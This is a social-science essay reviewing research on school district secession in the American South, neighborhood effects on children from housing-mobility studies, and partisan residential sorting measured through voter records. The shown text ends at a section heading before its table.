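*The Demographics of School District Secession* (Cooperstock, 2023) uses national data from 2000 to 2019 to compare places that attempted secession with the districts they belonged to. The share of residents with a college degree was among the strongest predictors of an attempt, and attempts were more likely where state law made them easier. The new districts tended to have whiter and more affluent residents and pupils than the districts they left, and secessions in the South drove this pattern. Cooperstock interprets secession as "social closure", in which a group protects its advantages by limiting who can share them. But the link with college degrees could also arise because graduates are more demanding about schools, or better at running a petition drive and hiring lawyers.

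K-12 Dive summarizes GAO's finding that, one year after the split, new districts had on average three times the share of white pupils and one-fifth the share of Black pupils that the remaining districts had. According to GAO, they also had half the share of pupils receiving free or reduced-price lunches. Because only a year had passed, most of the gap probably already existed within the original district.

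### Gardendale

A court had to decide why Gardendale, Alabama, wanted to leave the Jefferson County school district. The district had been under a federal desegregation order since the 1960s, and the Supreme Court had ruled that a district under such an order may not split if that would increase segregation, so Gardendale needed a judge's permission. By Wilson's figures, 88 percent of Gardendale's school-age children were white and 8 percent were Black, while the county's were split almost evenly between the two groups.

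In April 2017 Judge Madeline Haikala found that supporters' posts on social media showed "a desire to control the racial demographics" of the schools, Giving Compass reports. In one post quoted by Brookings, a supporter praised the town's churches and sports events as a true picture of the community and complained that its schools looked "totally different". Haikala still allowed residents to begin forming a district, then suspended her ruling when both sides planned to appeal. In 2018 a federal appeals court agreed that the purpose was to exclude Black children and blocked the secession.

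The posts are unusually direct evidence of motive, though they came from active supporters and can't show what every resident wanted. The court could examine motives closely because the desegregation order was still in force. The number of active orders has been falling for decades. Three communities in Mobile County formed their own districts after the county's desegregation case ended in 1997.

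### St. George

The campaign for a separate school district in St. George, Louisiana, has lasted about 15 years without success. St. George is in East Baton Rouge Parish (a parish is Louisiana's equivalent of a county). Three other communities in the parish, Baker, Zachary and Central, had already won separate districts through statewide votes in 1995, 1999 and 2006. Sparks reports that by 2017 these departures had left the parish district about $15 million poorer and nearly 90 percent nonwhite, although only one of the three new districts was majority white.

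Opponents stopped St. George's first attempt in 2013 by going door to door to explain what the split would cost. Supporters then tried to form a city before seeking a school district. In October 2019, 54 percent of voters inside the proposed city limits approved it. Baton Rouge's mayor, Sharon Weston Broome, told reporters that "race is a part of this equation" and pointed to the boundaries, according to Facing South's *School secession movement drives re-segregation* (2019).

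According to Ballotpedia's *Louisiana St. George Community School System Authority Amendment (May 2026)*, Baton Rouge officials sued, and in 2022 a trial judge blocked the new city of St. George, finding that it could not balance its budget and would cost Baton Rouge taxpayers $48 million a year. The Louisiana Supreme Court reversed that ruling in April 2024, partly because the lower courts had ignored what Baton Rouge would save by no longer serving the area. In 2025 the legislature agreed to put the school district to a statewide vote. The House passed the measure with exactly the 70 votes it needed, all from Republicans.

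On May 16, 2026, 64 percent of voters statewide and 69 percent in the parish rejected the amendment, according to WWNO's *Louisiana voters reject Amendment 2, ending bid for St. George school district* (2026). The parish schools avoided a $60 million budget shortfall. Malika Wyche, who helped lead the opposition, argued that parents can't seek an advantage for their own child without trying to disadvantage someone else's. Her argument, like Muldoon's objection to exit, holds only to the extent that one district's gain is another's loss. St. George's mayor, Dustin Yates, said he was disappointed for the city's children and for the families who had worked to create the district.

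The vote is weak evidence of what Louisianans think about secession, because all five amendments on the ballot failed. *Voter apathy evident as Louisianians reject all constitutional amendments* (Gallinaro, 2026) describes a grassroots effort to defeat them all. A measure on business inventory taxes also lost heavily, with over 66 percent against, according to Bloomberg Government's *Louisiana Voters Reject Constitutional Change to Inventory Taxes* (2026).

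St. George has since turned to charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. The city began looking for operators in September 2026, according to WBRZ's *City of St. George looking to partner with charter operators for school* (2026), and Yates promoted the plan in his first State of the City address in October. A charter school would give some families another choice but would not come with the taxing powers the city sought in May.

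### The case for leaving

Supporters of secession appeal first to local control. Chief Justice Warren Burger argued in *Milliken v. Bradley* that it lets residents take part in decisions and lets schools respond to local needs. Buchanan's point that small units strengthen voice also applies, because a parent who complains to the board of a small district speaks for a larger share of its voters. East Baton Rouge had 40,500 pupils in 2019, while most American districts have fewer than 2,500. St. George's plan would have delayed the gain in voice, since the governor was to appoint the first school board.

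Some communities also leave for reasons that have little to do with race. East Helena, Montana, ran its own elementary schools but sent its teenagers to high school in neighboring Helena. Once it had enough pupils, its voters approved a bond to build a high school for about 600. More than nine in ten pupils in both districts are white, and Sparks describes the split as amicable. Helena's superintendent saw a trade-off for parents between a small school near home and a large one with more advanced courses. Even an amicable split can harm the district left behind, however, and Helena High expected to shrink from 1,500 pupils to 1,100 and to have a higher share of poor pupils. In Maine, several new districts formed when towns undid earlier mergers.

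Stadler infers motives from results. She argues that if most new districts are richer and whiter and keep more local tax money, it is "not a mystery" why they left. But a community that wanted only smaller schools or more control would often produce the same results, because its property would leave with it. A state could distinguish the two motives by letting communities run their own schools while continuing to share their property taxes. Communities that still wanted to leave on those terms could more credibly claim that they wanted control.

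School quality is harder to judge. Pike Road's mayor, Gordon Stone, told the Associated Press that the town's schools were competing well in academics and athletics. But their pupils might also have done well in the county's schools, and the student body is changing as the new district attracts families.

### What happens to segregation

Taylor, Frankenberg and Siegel-Hawley (2019) studied the seven Southern counties where communities had seceded since 2000: five in Alabama, plus East Baton Rouge Parish in Louisiana and Shelby County in Tennessee. Together, these counties gained 18 new districts. The researchers used federal enrollment data, census data and digital maps of district boundaries to separate school segregation between districts from segregation within them. The table gives the average share of segregation that was between districts, as reported in *Study* (2019), a release from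 the American Educational Research Association.

| Groups compared | 2000 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| All racial groups | 57.7% | 63.8% |
| Black and white pupils | 59.9% | 70.3% |
| Hispanic and white pupils | 37.1% | 65.1% |

The between-district share of segregation can rise without an increase in the total, because a new boundary can shift existing segregation into that share even if no pupil moves. The shift still matters because school boards can't undo it and, after *Milliken*, neither can most courts.

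The residential findings were weaker. On average, new boundaries were not associated with a rise in residential segregation, at least in the short term. In three counties with a long history of secession, however, district lines contributed substantially to the separation of residents, including those without children in public schools. This could be because families gradually sort themselves around a new boundary, or because secessions began earliest in the most divided counties.

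Brookings examined Alabama's new districts more closely and called the effect on segregation complicated. It compared each school's racial makeup with that of children living within two miles, first counting only those inside the new district and then counting all of them. Schools roughly matched the children inside the district. But schools in five districts looked whiter than the full group, which suggests that the boundaries had excluded nearby minority families.

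Yet of the five high schools with figures from before and after the split, only Satsuma's became whiter, with its white share rising from 78 to 86 percent. The share fell from 95 to 82 percent in Boaz and from 63 to 55 percent in Leeds. Brookings suggests that demographic change may explain part of this, and that attendance zones had often separated pupils before any secession. The high school in Chickasaw, one of the new districts, is 72 percent Black. Brookings concludes that secession may not increase segregation in the short run but may "entrench and calcify" the existing pattern.

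Six of the seven new districts received more state and local funding per pupil than the county district they had left, by $196 to $1,387. The seventh, Chickasaw, received $479 less. These are differences between neighboring districts, so they don't show how much each community gained by leaving.

### The missing comparison

A falling white share in Boaz doesn't show whether secession increased segregation there, because the share might have fallen more or less if Boaz had stayed in the county district, and case studies can't observe that alternative. If the county district had stayed whole, officials might have redrawn attendance zones to mix pupils or left the zones unchanged. White families might have stayed, moved to another county or paid for private schools. If many would have gone private, secession could have kept some of them in the public system, as Urquiola's finding of lower private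 enrollment in areas with more districts suggests.

How much school district secession increased separation in the Memphis area depends on what it is compared with. Michigan Public (2022) recounts that the city's mostly nonwhite school system dissolved in 2011 because of financial trouble and merged with the wealthier, mostly white Shelby County district. In 2013, Tennessee passed a law that let six suburbs leave the merged district. The split looks like a large step toward separation when compared with the merged district. But the city and its suburbs already had separate districts before 2011, so compared with that period, it looks more like a return to the old arrangement, with more boundaries.

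Places that tried to secede and failed are a better comparison for successful secessions than the counties they belong to, because they also wanted to leave. Signal Mountain, Tennessee, sent representatives to study the new Memphis districts, then dropped its own plan after the county school board opposed it. Researchers could track both groups over time, although a town that gives up may have been less determined, or less divided from its neighbors, from the start.

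## Experiments and natural experiments on neighborhood effects

In *The Truly Disadvantaged* (1987), the sociologist William Julius Wilson argued that poor Black neighborhoods in northern cities deteriorated partly because better-off Black families moved away. Segregation had kept teachers, shopkeepers and factory workers on the same streets as the poor. Many left when other neighborhoods opened to them, just as factory jobs were disappearing from the cities. The people who remained had fewer neighbors who could tell them about a job or keep a church going, and their children knew fewer adults with steady work. Wilson gave more weight to the loss of jobs, but the departures matter to the case against exit because they may have isolated those who stayed, even though the families who left did nothing wrong.

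### Rival explanations

Massey and Denton disagreed with Wilson in *American Apartheid* (1993), arguing that racial segregation can concentrate poverty even if no middle-class family leaves. Suppose a quarter of a city's families are Black, nobody moves, and a recession raises Black poverty from 20 to 40 percent while white poverty stays at 10 percent. If every neighborhood has the same racial mix, the poverty rate in each rises from 12.5 to 17.5 percent. If Black and white families live entirely apart, the rate in Black neighborhoods rises from 20 to 40 percent.

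The sociologist Robert Sampson asked how such a neighborhood might harm its residents. He, Stephen Raudenbush and Felton Earls surveyed 8,782 residents of 343 Chicago neighborhoods. They reported in 1997 that violence was lower where neighbors trusted each other and said they would step in if, for instance, children were skipping school. Sampson calls this combination collective efficacy. It was weaker in poor neighborhoods and in those where people moved often, so frequent departures could weaken it even if the people leaving were no richer than those staying.

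These accounts all drew on comparisons between neighborhoods, where the selection problem is severe.

### Moving to Opportunity

Between 1994 and 1998, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development used a lottery to test how neighborhoods affect families. The experiment, Moving to Opportunity, enrolled 4,604 low-income families with children in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. All lived in public or subsidized housing in census tracts where at least 40 percent of residents were poor. One group received help from a housing counselor and a rent voucher that, for the first year, they could use only in tracts with a poverty rate below 10 percent. A second group received an ordinary voucher, known as Section 8, which they could use anywhere. The control group received no voucher but could stay in public housing.

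In the early results, adults who received vouchers felt safer and had better mental and physical health. *Conjectures on some curious connections among social status, calorie restriction, hunger, fatness, and longevity* describes a follow-up of the women after 10 to 15 years, in which severe obesity was less common in the restricted-voucher group than in the other two, and levels of glycated hemoglobin, a marker of diabetes, were lower. But adults and older teenagers in families that received vouchers earned no more than the control group, and many researchers concluded that neighborhoods mattered little for economic success.

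Once the younger children had grown up, Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, looked them up in tax records. Among children who were under 13 at the time of the lottery, those in the restricted-voucher group had incomes $1,624 a year higher in their mid-twenties than those in the control group. Only 48 percent of their families had used the voucher. If an unused voucher had no effect, the whole difference came from that 48 percent, and the gain for each child who moved was about $1,624 ÷ 0.48, or $3,400. The paper's own estimate is $3,477, which is 31 percent of the control group's average income. These children were also more likely to go to college, and the girls were less likely to become single mothers.

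Children who were 13 to 18 at the time of the lottery showed no gain; their estimated incomes were $967 lower, but the difference could be due to chance. Chetty, Hendren and Katz suggest that moving somewhere very different disrupts a teenager's life, and that a 15-year-old has too few years left at home to make up for it. The experiment can't confirm this, because every child who moved younger also spent longer in the new neighborhood. The parents' earnings showed no detectable change either, though the estimate doesn't rule out a gain of up to 12 percent.

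When researchers divide a trial into many subgroups, some will show an effect by chance. Chetty, Hendren and Katz had predicted the age pattern from other data before they looked for it in the trial. After adjusting for the number of subgroups, they still put the odds of a chance result for the younger children below 1 in 100.

The ordinary vouchers are especially relevant to defenders of exit because they let families choose where to move. Families could have made the same moves as the restricted group, but the moves they chose reduced their children's exposure to poverty by 12 percentage points, compared with 22 for the restricted vouchers, and their children's income gain was about half as large. These families may have valued living near relatives more than a low poverty rate, or they may have been unable to find a landlord without a counselor's help.

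### How much each year is worth

Chetty and Hendren (2018), in *The Impacts of Neighborhoods on Intergenerational Mobility I*, estimated the value of time spent in a place from the tax records of more than seven million families who moved between counties or commuting zones (groups of counties that share a labor market). They compared children who made similar moves at different ages. For each year of childhood in the new area, a child's adult income moved about 4 percent of the way from what children in the old area earned to what children in the new one earned. The pattern held for moves between the ages of 9 and 23:

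gain = 0.04 × (23 − age at move) × difference between the two areas

Suppose children who grow up in one area end up ten percentiles higher in the national income ranking than children in another area whose parents have the same income. A child who moves to the better area at age 9 gains 5.6 percentiles, while a sibling who moves at 15 gains 3.2. Moving in the other direction at those ages lowers their ranks by the same amounts.

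The estimate is unbiased even if families who move to a better area are more ambitious for their children, as long as they are equally ambitious whether they move when the child is 9 or 15. Comparing siblings gave the same 4 percent, as did looking only at families who left during mass departures after events such as factory closures and natural disasters. The most persuasive check used places where boys do better than girls or the reverse. When a family with a son and a daughter moved to an area that was especially good for boys, the son gained more than the daughter, in proportion to his years there. Few parents could have known about such differences, let alone chosen a home because of them.

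Teenagers gain in Chetty and Hendren's study but not in Moving to Opportunity, probably because the two studies make different comparisons. Every family in Chetty and Hendren's data made a long move, so all the children experienced the disruption of moving, and it doesn't affect the comparison between them. In Moving to Opportunity, most of the control group stayed in or near familiar neighborhoods.

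### Families who did not pick the moment or the place

Parents who enter a housing lottery want to leave, and their children may gain more from moving than others would. Demolitions in Chicago allow a test on families who had not volunteered to move. In the 1990s, burst pipes and failing heating forced the city's housing authority to close some public housing towers while others in the same projects stayed open. *Moved to Opportunity* (Chyn 2018) compared children from 20 closed towers with children from 33 that remained. Three years later, the displaced families lived in neighborhoods with 21 percent less poverty and 42 percent less violent crime. As young adults, their children earned 16 percent more than the comparison group, a gain of only $602 a year, and had 14 percent fewer arrests for violent crime. Those who moved as teenagers also gained, but less than those who moved when they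 were younger.

Chicago also had an older program, named after Dorothy Gautreaux, a public housing tenant who helped bring a suit in 1966 accusing the housing authority of confining its new buildings to Black neighborhoods. Under the settlement, counselors moved about 7,100 families between 1976 and 1998, aiming for areas that were less than 30 percent Black. They couldn't find enough landlords there who would rent to Black tenants, so they placed some families in Black neighborhoods that seemed to be improving. Because staff placed families mainly in order of registration, the families sent to each kind of neighborhood were similar once researchers controlled for where they had lived before.

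Chyn, Collinson and Sandler (2025), in *The Long-Run Effects of America's Largest Residential Racial Desegregation Program*, followed the children of participating families for almost 40 years. Those placed in mostly white neighborhoods earned 20 percent more in their mid-twenties than those placed in Black ones, and had earned $34,000 more in total by age 38. They were ten percentage points more likely to own a home by their mid-thirties and seven points more likely to be married. As adults, they also chose more mixed neighborhoods, which averaged 35 percent Black, about ten points lower than in the comparison group. If that is typical, some of the sorting that looks like taste results from where people's parents were able to live.

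### Changing the place instead

Between 1993 and 2010, the federal HOPE VI program tore down 262 of the worst public housing projects and replaced them with a mix of subsidized and market-rate homes, at a cost of $17 billion. *Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods* (Chetty, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) matched these projects with similar ones that had not been rebuilt. Average household income in the rebuilt neighborhoods rose by 45 percent relative to the others. The whole increase came from richer people moving in, and the incomes of adults who had lived there beforehand did not change.

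Children who moved into the new public housing units spent about five years there on average and later earned 16 percent more than children in the matched projects. The boys were also 20 percent less likely to end up in prison or jail. Each extra year in the new units added 2.8 percent to a child's household income as an adult, and comparing siblings gave a similar estimate.

A neighborhood's effect on children can therefore improve when its surroundings and residents change, which makes it more plausible that the effect could worsen when residents leave. But the program also replaced the buildings and displaced most of the original tenants. Earlier research found that children displaced by such demolitions did better in the long run, but their families no longer lived near friends and relatives. Chetty, Diamond and colleagues do not subtract this loss from the gains they report.

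### Those who leave and those who stay

If children gain by leaving Lowfield, that is an argument for making exit easier. The charge against exit concerns the children still in Lowfield and whether their lives get worse because others went. Moving to Opportunity can't tell us. Its control group shows how children fare in a very poor neighborhood, but not how the same children would have fared had more of their neighbors left or stayed. A full account of a departure would add up three effects:

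total effect = gain to those who leave + effect on their new neighbors + effect on those who stay

The mobility studies estimate the first term. HOPE VI offers some evidence on the second, because children already living near the rebuilt projects did no better or worse afterwards.

Chyn's comparison group is relevant to the third term because it consisted of children who stayed in a project while neighboring towers emptied. If the departures harmed them, some of the 16 percent gap would be a loss to the stayers instead of a gain to the movers. That probably isn't the main explanation, because other studies found that crime fell around demolished public housing, which should have helped the families still there. The people who left were also as poor as those who stayed, whereas Wilson was concerned with the loss of better-off neighbors. To test his claim directly, a government would have to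 pay better-off families to leave some poor neighborhoods and not others, and the available substitutes for that experiment are historical.

### Northern cities after the Great Migration

In *Can you move to opportunity?*, Derenoncourt (2022) studied what happened to northern cities that received many Black southerners between 1940 and 1970. Like Boustan, she predicted arrivals from conditions in southern counties and older migration routes. Many of these cities were among the best places in the country for a Black child to get an education in 1940, but several were among the worst places for children born in the 1980s to get ahead.

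Derenoncourt estimates that an inflow of Black southerners one standard deviation larger (roughly the typical difference between a city and the average) lowered the adult incomes of children from poor families by about 11 percent two generations later. The changes that followed the migration account for 27 percent of today's gap between Black and white children's upward mobility in the urban North. Nearly all of the loss came from the places themselves, and she found no sign that it came from changes in the families living there. Black men lost the most, and Black women lost much less. White men from poor families lost little, which suggests that the decline of manufacturing was not the main cause, since it would have hurt them too. An inflow of white southerners did not lower children's later incomes in this way.

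White families' departure from city neighborhoods and public schools was one of several changes in these cities. Murder and incarceration rates rose, riots broke out in the late 1960s, and city governments spent more on police but no more on schools, health or infrastructure. Derenoncourt can't isolate the effect of white departures, so the 27 percent figure is the combined effect of everything that followed the arrivals. It is still the best evidence that a population's reactions to newcomers, including exit, can damage a place for decades.

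The migrants nearly doubled their wages by leaving the South, and Somin holds up their move as a model of exit. Yet their grandchildren's generation in the North now does no better than Black children growing up in the South. In an interview about the paper, Derenoncourt argues that helping people move is not enough and that governments must also support communities where they are.

### Segregated metropolitan areas

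Comparing whole metropolitan areas counts leavers and stayers together, so the results don't depend on which families within a city ended up in which neighborhood. Cutler and Glaeser (1997) used this approach to study young adults in *Are Ghettos Good or Bad?* Black residents of more segregated cities were less likely to finish high school, earned less, and were more likely to be single mothers or to be out of both work and school. A one-standard-deviation reduction in segregation would remove about a third of the Black-white gap on most of these measures.

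Poor outcomes could also cause segregation, if white residents avoid a struggling Black population. Cutler and Glaeser therefore looked at differences in segregation that stemmed from rivers and other topography, and from how local governments raised money. The second source is open to doubt because local finance can affect schools directly.

Ananat (2011), in *The Wrong Side(s) of the Tracks*, found a cleaner source of variation in nineteenth-century railroads. Tracks that divided a city into many pieces later made it easier to keep Black and white neighborhoods apart. She measured the division as

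railroad division index = 1 − Σ a²

where a is each piece's share of the city's land. The index is 0 for an undivided city, 0.5 for one cut into equal halves and 0.75 for one cut into equal quarters. Ananat compared cities with similar lengths of track in different layouts, so that a busy rail hub was not simply set against a quiet town. Segregation raised Black poverty and widened the income gap between the races, while white poverty fell.

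Chyn, Haggag and Stuart (2026), in *The Effects of Racial Segregation on Intergenerational Mobility*, applied the railroad method to newer data on children's adult incomes. According to an American Economic Association interview with Chyn, *The wrong side of the tracks* (2026), a one standard deviation increase in segregation, roughly the difference between Minneapolis and Philadelphia, lowers the adult income of Black children from the poorest families by about $4,200 a year, or 16 percent. Black children from well-off families lose about 7 percent, and white children from the poorest families lose about 9 percent. The loss for poor white children seems at odds with Ananat's finding that segregation reduces white poverty. Ananat looked at the people living in a city and the newer study at the people who grew up there, but that difference may not fully explain the discrepancy.

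These figures measure the harm from segregation whatever its cause, including covenants, zoning and violence, so they can't be attributed to exit alone. They do bear on one possible reading of Wilson. His argument that poor Black families lose when better-off ones leave could be read to imply that the poor benefited when discrimination kept everyone in the same district. Cutler and Glaeser show that this is possible in theory, because people who leave ignore what their neighbors lose, and discrimination discourages leaving as a tax would. But Black residents of highly segregated cities did worse than those elsewhere, so any such benefit was too small to outweigh the harm. Barriers to exit are therefore a poor remedy, even if Wilson was right that departures hurt the people left behind.

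### When living together helps

Refugees in Scandinavia provide the best evidence that clustering can do some good. From the mid-1980s Sweden placed new refugees in towns across the country instead of letting them choose. Per-Anders Edin, Peter Fredriksson and Olof Åslund used these placements in a 2003 study and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the concentration of people from the same country raised less-skilled immigrants' earnings by 13 percent. A simple comparison had made the enclaves look harmful because immigrants with poorer prospects were more likely to move to them. In a 2009 study of a similar Danish policy, Anna Piil Damm estimated the gain at about 18 percent, and her results suggest that fellow countrymen passed on information about jobs.

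Neighborhood effects depend heavily on who the neighbors are. In Sweden, members of high-earning ethnic groups gained more from living in an enclave than members of low-earning ones. In the United States, *When Are Ghettos Bad?* by Cutler, Glaeser and Vigdor likewise found that living near compatriots helped mainly the more educated immigrant groups. Damm and Christian Dustmann returned to the Danish refugees in 2014 and found that boys placed in areas where more young people had criminal convictions were more likely to be convicted later.

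This fits Merry's view that separation and disadvantage need not go together. A group can gain from living close together when its members have skills and job contacts to share, but a group that discrimination has kept poor has fewer of these. The Scandinavian enclaves were also far less isolated than a Chicago housing project, and their residents had access to a generous welfare state.

### Neighbors, schools, money or policing

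The best-established harm of worse neighborhoods is to children's later earnings. Across the American housing programs, which had quite different designs, a better neighborhood was estimated to raise children's income in early adulthood by 16 to 31 percent. For adults, there is good evidence of harm to health but little evidence of harm to earnings. Estimates of how departures affect the people who stay are much less certain, and the remedy depends on what causes the harm.

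**Neighbors.** HOPE VI, which rebuilt public housing projects, provides the strongest evidence that neighbors affect children's outcomes. Chetty, Diamond and colleagues looked at children living within a mile of each rebuilt project who were the same age, sex and race as the children inside it. The program raised the project children's later earnings more where these peers came from richer families, and had no effect where the peers were poorest, despite the new buildings. Peers in a child's own school year mattered far more than those a year older or younger, as one would expect if the benefit came from spending time together. Phone records showed that residents of rebuilt projects spent more time in the surrounding area.

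Friendship across class lines may be part of the reason. In *Social capital I* (2022), Chetty, Jackson and colleagues used 21 billion Facebook friendships to measure how many well-off friends poorer people have, and found that poor children rise further in places where such friendships are common. That is a correlation, but the HOPE VI study also found more of these friendships in high schools near rebuilt projects. *Social capital II* (2022), the companion paper to *Social capital I*, traced about half of the shortage of cross-class friendships to a lack of contact in places such as schools and churches, and the other half to people's tendency to befriend others of their own class even when they do meet. Soon's proposal to arrange the places where people meet would therefore address only part of the problem.

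**Schools.** Families who moved with vouchers or after demolitions often ended up with schools about as good as their old ones, so schools can't explain most of their children's gains. Children already living around HOPE VI projects attended many of the same schools but didn't benefit from the rebuilding. Schools look more important in comparisons between cities. Chyn, Haggag and Stuart found that more segregated cities spend less per person on public services, mainly because they spend less on schools, and that their white residents are less supportive of programs for the poor. *The Long Run Impacts of Court-Ordered Desegregation* reports lasting gains for Black pupils from desegregation orders, but almost entirely in the South.

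Higher parental income probably doesn't explain the children's gains, because parents in these programs earned no more after moving. A neighborhood's poverty seems to matter more for children's earnings than its racial makeup. Only 18 percent of the Moving to Opportunity families who reached low-poverty neighborhoods lived in majority-white ones, yet the program raised children's earnings by about as much as Gautreaux did. Racial makeup mattered more for whom the Gautreaux children married and where they lived as adults.

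**Policing.** Boys and men often show the largest effects, and crime and punishment are an obvious reason. Chyn told the American Economic Association (2018) that safer and more stable communities seemed to explain the gains after the Chicago demolitions, though he couldn't say which features mattered most. *New research documents the high cost of residential racial segregation* (Equitable Growth) separates the effect of segregation in northern cities from that of Black migration, and links segregation to harsher policing and higher Black imprisonment. Since crime also rose in the cities Derenoncourt studied, the evidence doesn't show how much of the harm came from crime and how much from the response to it.

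## Voter records on political sorting by place

Americans live apart by politics as well as by race and income. In *The Big Sort* (2008), the journalist Bill Bishop argued that they increasingly live among people who share their politics, and that this is dangerous for the country. He thought that people choose where to live for the way of life there, not for the party of the neighbors. Because such tastes go with party, Democrats and Republicans end up in different places. Researchers have since obtained records on nearly every registered voter, which show how far the parties live apart and how much of the recent change came from moving.

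### The dispute over the Big Sort

Bishop and his collaborator Robert Cushing used presidential election results. They called a county a "landslide county" if one party beat the other by at least 20 percentage points. The share of voters living in such counties rose from 27 percent in 1976 to 48 percent in 2004, two years with close national results.

The political scientists Abrams and Fiorina (2012) objected in *“The Big Sort” That Wasn't* that presidential votes depend heavily on who is running. In 1976 Gerald Ford, a moderate Republican from the Midwest, faced Jimmy Carter, a moderate Democrat from the South. Voters placed them 1.85 points apart on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. In 2004 they placed George W. Bush and John Kerry 2.45 points apart. A county with the same residents and the same opinions in both years could still have split more unevenly in 2004. Presidential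 votes also don't always match votes for other offices. In 2004 Montana voters favored Bush by 20 points and elected a Democratic governor.

The choice of years also exaggerates the trend. By Bishop's own figures, an average of 33 percent of the population lived in landslide counties in elections up to 1976, and 43 percent in elections after 1984. That ten-point rise is small by historical standards, since the share rose from under 20 percent in 1896 to over 50 percent in 1904.

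Abrams and Fiorina preferred party registration to presidential votes as a measure of sorting because registration doesn't change with the candidates. In the 21 states with usable records, the share of the population living in counties where one party led in registration by at least 20 points fell from 50 percent in 1976 to 15 percent in 2008. But county landslides in the presidential vote had become about twice as common in those states by 2004.

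Part of that fall reflects the growing number of independents. Suppose a county has 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans, and a fifth of each group become independents. The Democratic lead drops from 20 points to 16, so the county no longer counts as a landslide, although Democrats still outnumber Republicans by three to two. Abrams and Fiorina allowed for this by lowering the threshold to ten points, and the share still fell from 69 to 22 percent. Most of the lost landslides were Democratic, as one would expect if white southerners were leaving a party that had once dominated their counties.

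Comparing two distant years can also hide a change of direction. Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2014), in *Partisan Sorting in the United States, 1972-2012*, found that counties tended to become more competitive in the 1970s and 1980s, but partisan sorting was under way by 1996. They attribute the sorting mainly to the realignment of the South and voting in party strongholds, and only in small part to migration.

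Bishop replied that the trend had continued in the 2008 election and that landslide counties were only a way to illustrate it. Abrams and Fiorina left open whether sorting was happening. They said county figures could not settle the question, because a single county can contain both Harlem and the Upper East Side.

### Precincts and nearest neighbors

Kaplan, Spenkuch and Sullivan (2022) measured sorting in *Partisan spatial sorting in the United States* using election results down to the precinct, the area served by one polling place. They found that sorting has risen sharply since the middle of the twentieth century. Within states, partisans are now more clustered than at any time since the Civil War. However, partisanship still varies much less between precincts than among the people within them.

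The two findings are compatible because a visible split between places can account for little of the total disagreement. For example, a state with only Democrats and Republicans might have half its precincts at 60 percent Democratic and half at 40 percent. If Democrats are scored as 1 and Republicans as 0, the variance among all voters is 0.25 and the variance between precinct averages is 0.01, or 4 percent of the total. If the precincts move to 70 and 30 percent, the between-precinct share quadruples, but only to 16 percent.

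Researchers disagree somewhat about the historical record. David Darmofal, a guest on the Niskanen Center's *Is Demographic and Geographic Polarization Overstated?*, studied elections from 1828 to 2016 and found no marked increase in spatial polarization, while Kaplan and colleagues find clustering at a record level. The recent rise looks steeper when measured from the mid-twentieth century, when divisions were unusually low, but that doesn't fully explain the difference between their findings.

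Brown and Enos (2021) measured each voter's exposure to their 1,000 nearest registered neighbors instead of using precincts. About three in ten of the median partisan's neighborhood encounters would be with the other party, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Democrats and Republicans Live Segregated Even within Neighborhoods, Harvard Researchers Find*. The most isolated voters are Democrats in dense cities such as New York. For a tenth of them, only about one in ten encounters would be with the other party, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Democrats and Republicans do live in different worlds* (2021). The separation also appears in suburbs, in small cities and within single neighborhoods, so it isn't only a division between city and country.

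Racial segregation does not fully explain partisan segregation either. White Democrats are about as exposed to Republicans as white Republicans are to Democrats, and more exposed than Democrats of other races. Brown and Enos take this as a sign that white voters live near other white voters regardless of party, which mixes the parties. Enos told the Gazette that partisan segregation would be even higher if white people were more willing to live near people of other races.

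The Gazette also reports that most partisans live with segregation that would count as high in research on race. Straus (2026) disputes this kind of comparison in *Measuring and Modeling Partisan Geographic Segregation with Expected Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, a master's thesis that uses a measure closely related to Roberto's Divergence Index. Straus objects to leaving out nonpartisans and finds partisan segregation far milder than racial segregation. Brown and Enos included nonpartisans but had to estimate which party they leaned toward, so neither method avoids the problem of voters who declare no party.

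Wong (2025) compared registered Democrats and Republicans inside and outside town limits and found that residents of unincorporated areas, which have no municipal government, are 14 percent more Republican. The gap remained after Wong adjusted for other likely explanations. People who want low taxes and few rules may be choosing places without a municipal government, which would fit Tiebout's model, but a comparison of current addresses can't show whether they moved there for that reason or were there all along.

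Partisans are also segregated at work, though less than they are where they live. Marginal Revolution's *Democrats are more politically segregated than are Republicans* (2026) quotes a study of more than 45 million workers in which the average Democrat's coworkers were 11.7 percentage points more Democratic than the average Republican's. The gap shrank to 2.9 points after the researchers controlled for geography, industry and occupation, so about three-quarters of it is associated with those factors.

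### The rise from 2008 to 2020

In *Sources and Extent of Rising Partisan Segregation in the U.S.*, Brown, Cantoni and colleagues (2025) followed 143 million registered voters in 29 states and Washington, D.C. They used files from two commercial vendors, one covering 2008 to 2018 and the other 2012 to 2020. Their measures of segregation exclude independents.

Partisan segregation rose at every level examined, from congressional districts down to census blocks with a few dozen residents. In 2008, a fifth of voters lived in counties where Democrats made up less than about 40 percent or more than about 80 percent of the two parties' registrants. By 2018, 25.7 percent did, an increase equivalent to 6.1 million voters. Segregation between neighborhoods in the same county also increased. The average county's dissimilarity index, calculated across census tracts, rose by 2.1 points to about 0.24.

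These changes are steady but modest for a decade. The standard deviation of the Democratic share, which measures how widely places differ, rose by 7.7 percent across counties between 2008 and 2018 and by 4.5 percent across tracts between 2012 and 2020. Presidential votes in all 50 states also show a rise since 2008, despite a slight fall between 2016 and 2020.

### How towns can separate without anyone moving

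Suppose Highfield and Lowfield have 100 voters each. Highfield has 55 Democrats and 45 Republicans, and Lowfield has 45 Democrats and 55 Republicans, so dissimilarity is 0.10. Then five of Highfield's Republicans become Democrats and five of Lowfield's Democrats become Republicans. Highfield is now 60 percent Democratic and Lowfield 60 percent Republican, and dissimilarity has doubled to 0.20 even though no one has moved.

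The same map would result if nobody changed party and five Republicans from Highfield traded homes with five Democrats from Lowfield. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to follow individual voters. Brown and colleagues did so and calculated how much each source of change added to an area's Democratic share:

contribution = (R × change in D − D × change in R) ÷ (D + R)²

Here D and R are the numbers of Democrats and Republicans at the start. In Highfield, the five switches add (45 × 5 + 55 × 5) ÷ 10,000, or 0.05, the whole rise from 55 to 60 percent. Five newly registered Democrats would have added only about 0.02, because a new registration adds a Democrat without removing a Republican.

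### Where the change came from

The table gives each source's share of the total change. "More Democratic" areas are those where the Democratic share rose, whatever its starting level. The county figures cover 2008 to 2018, and the tract figures cover 2012 to 2020.

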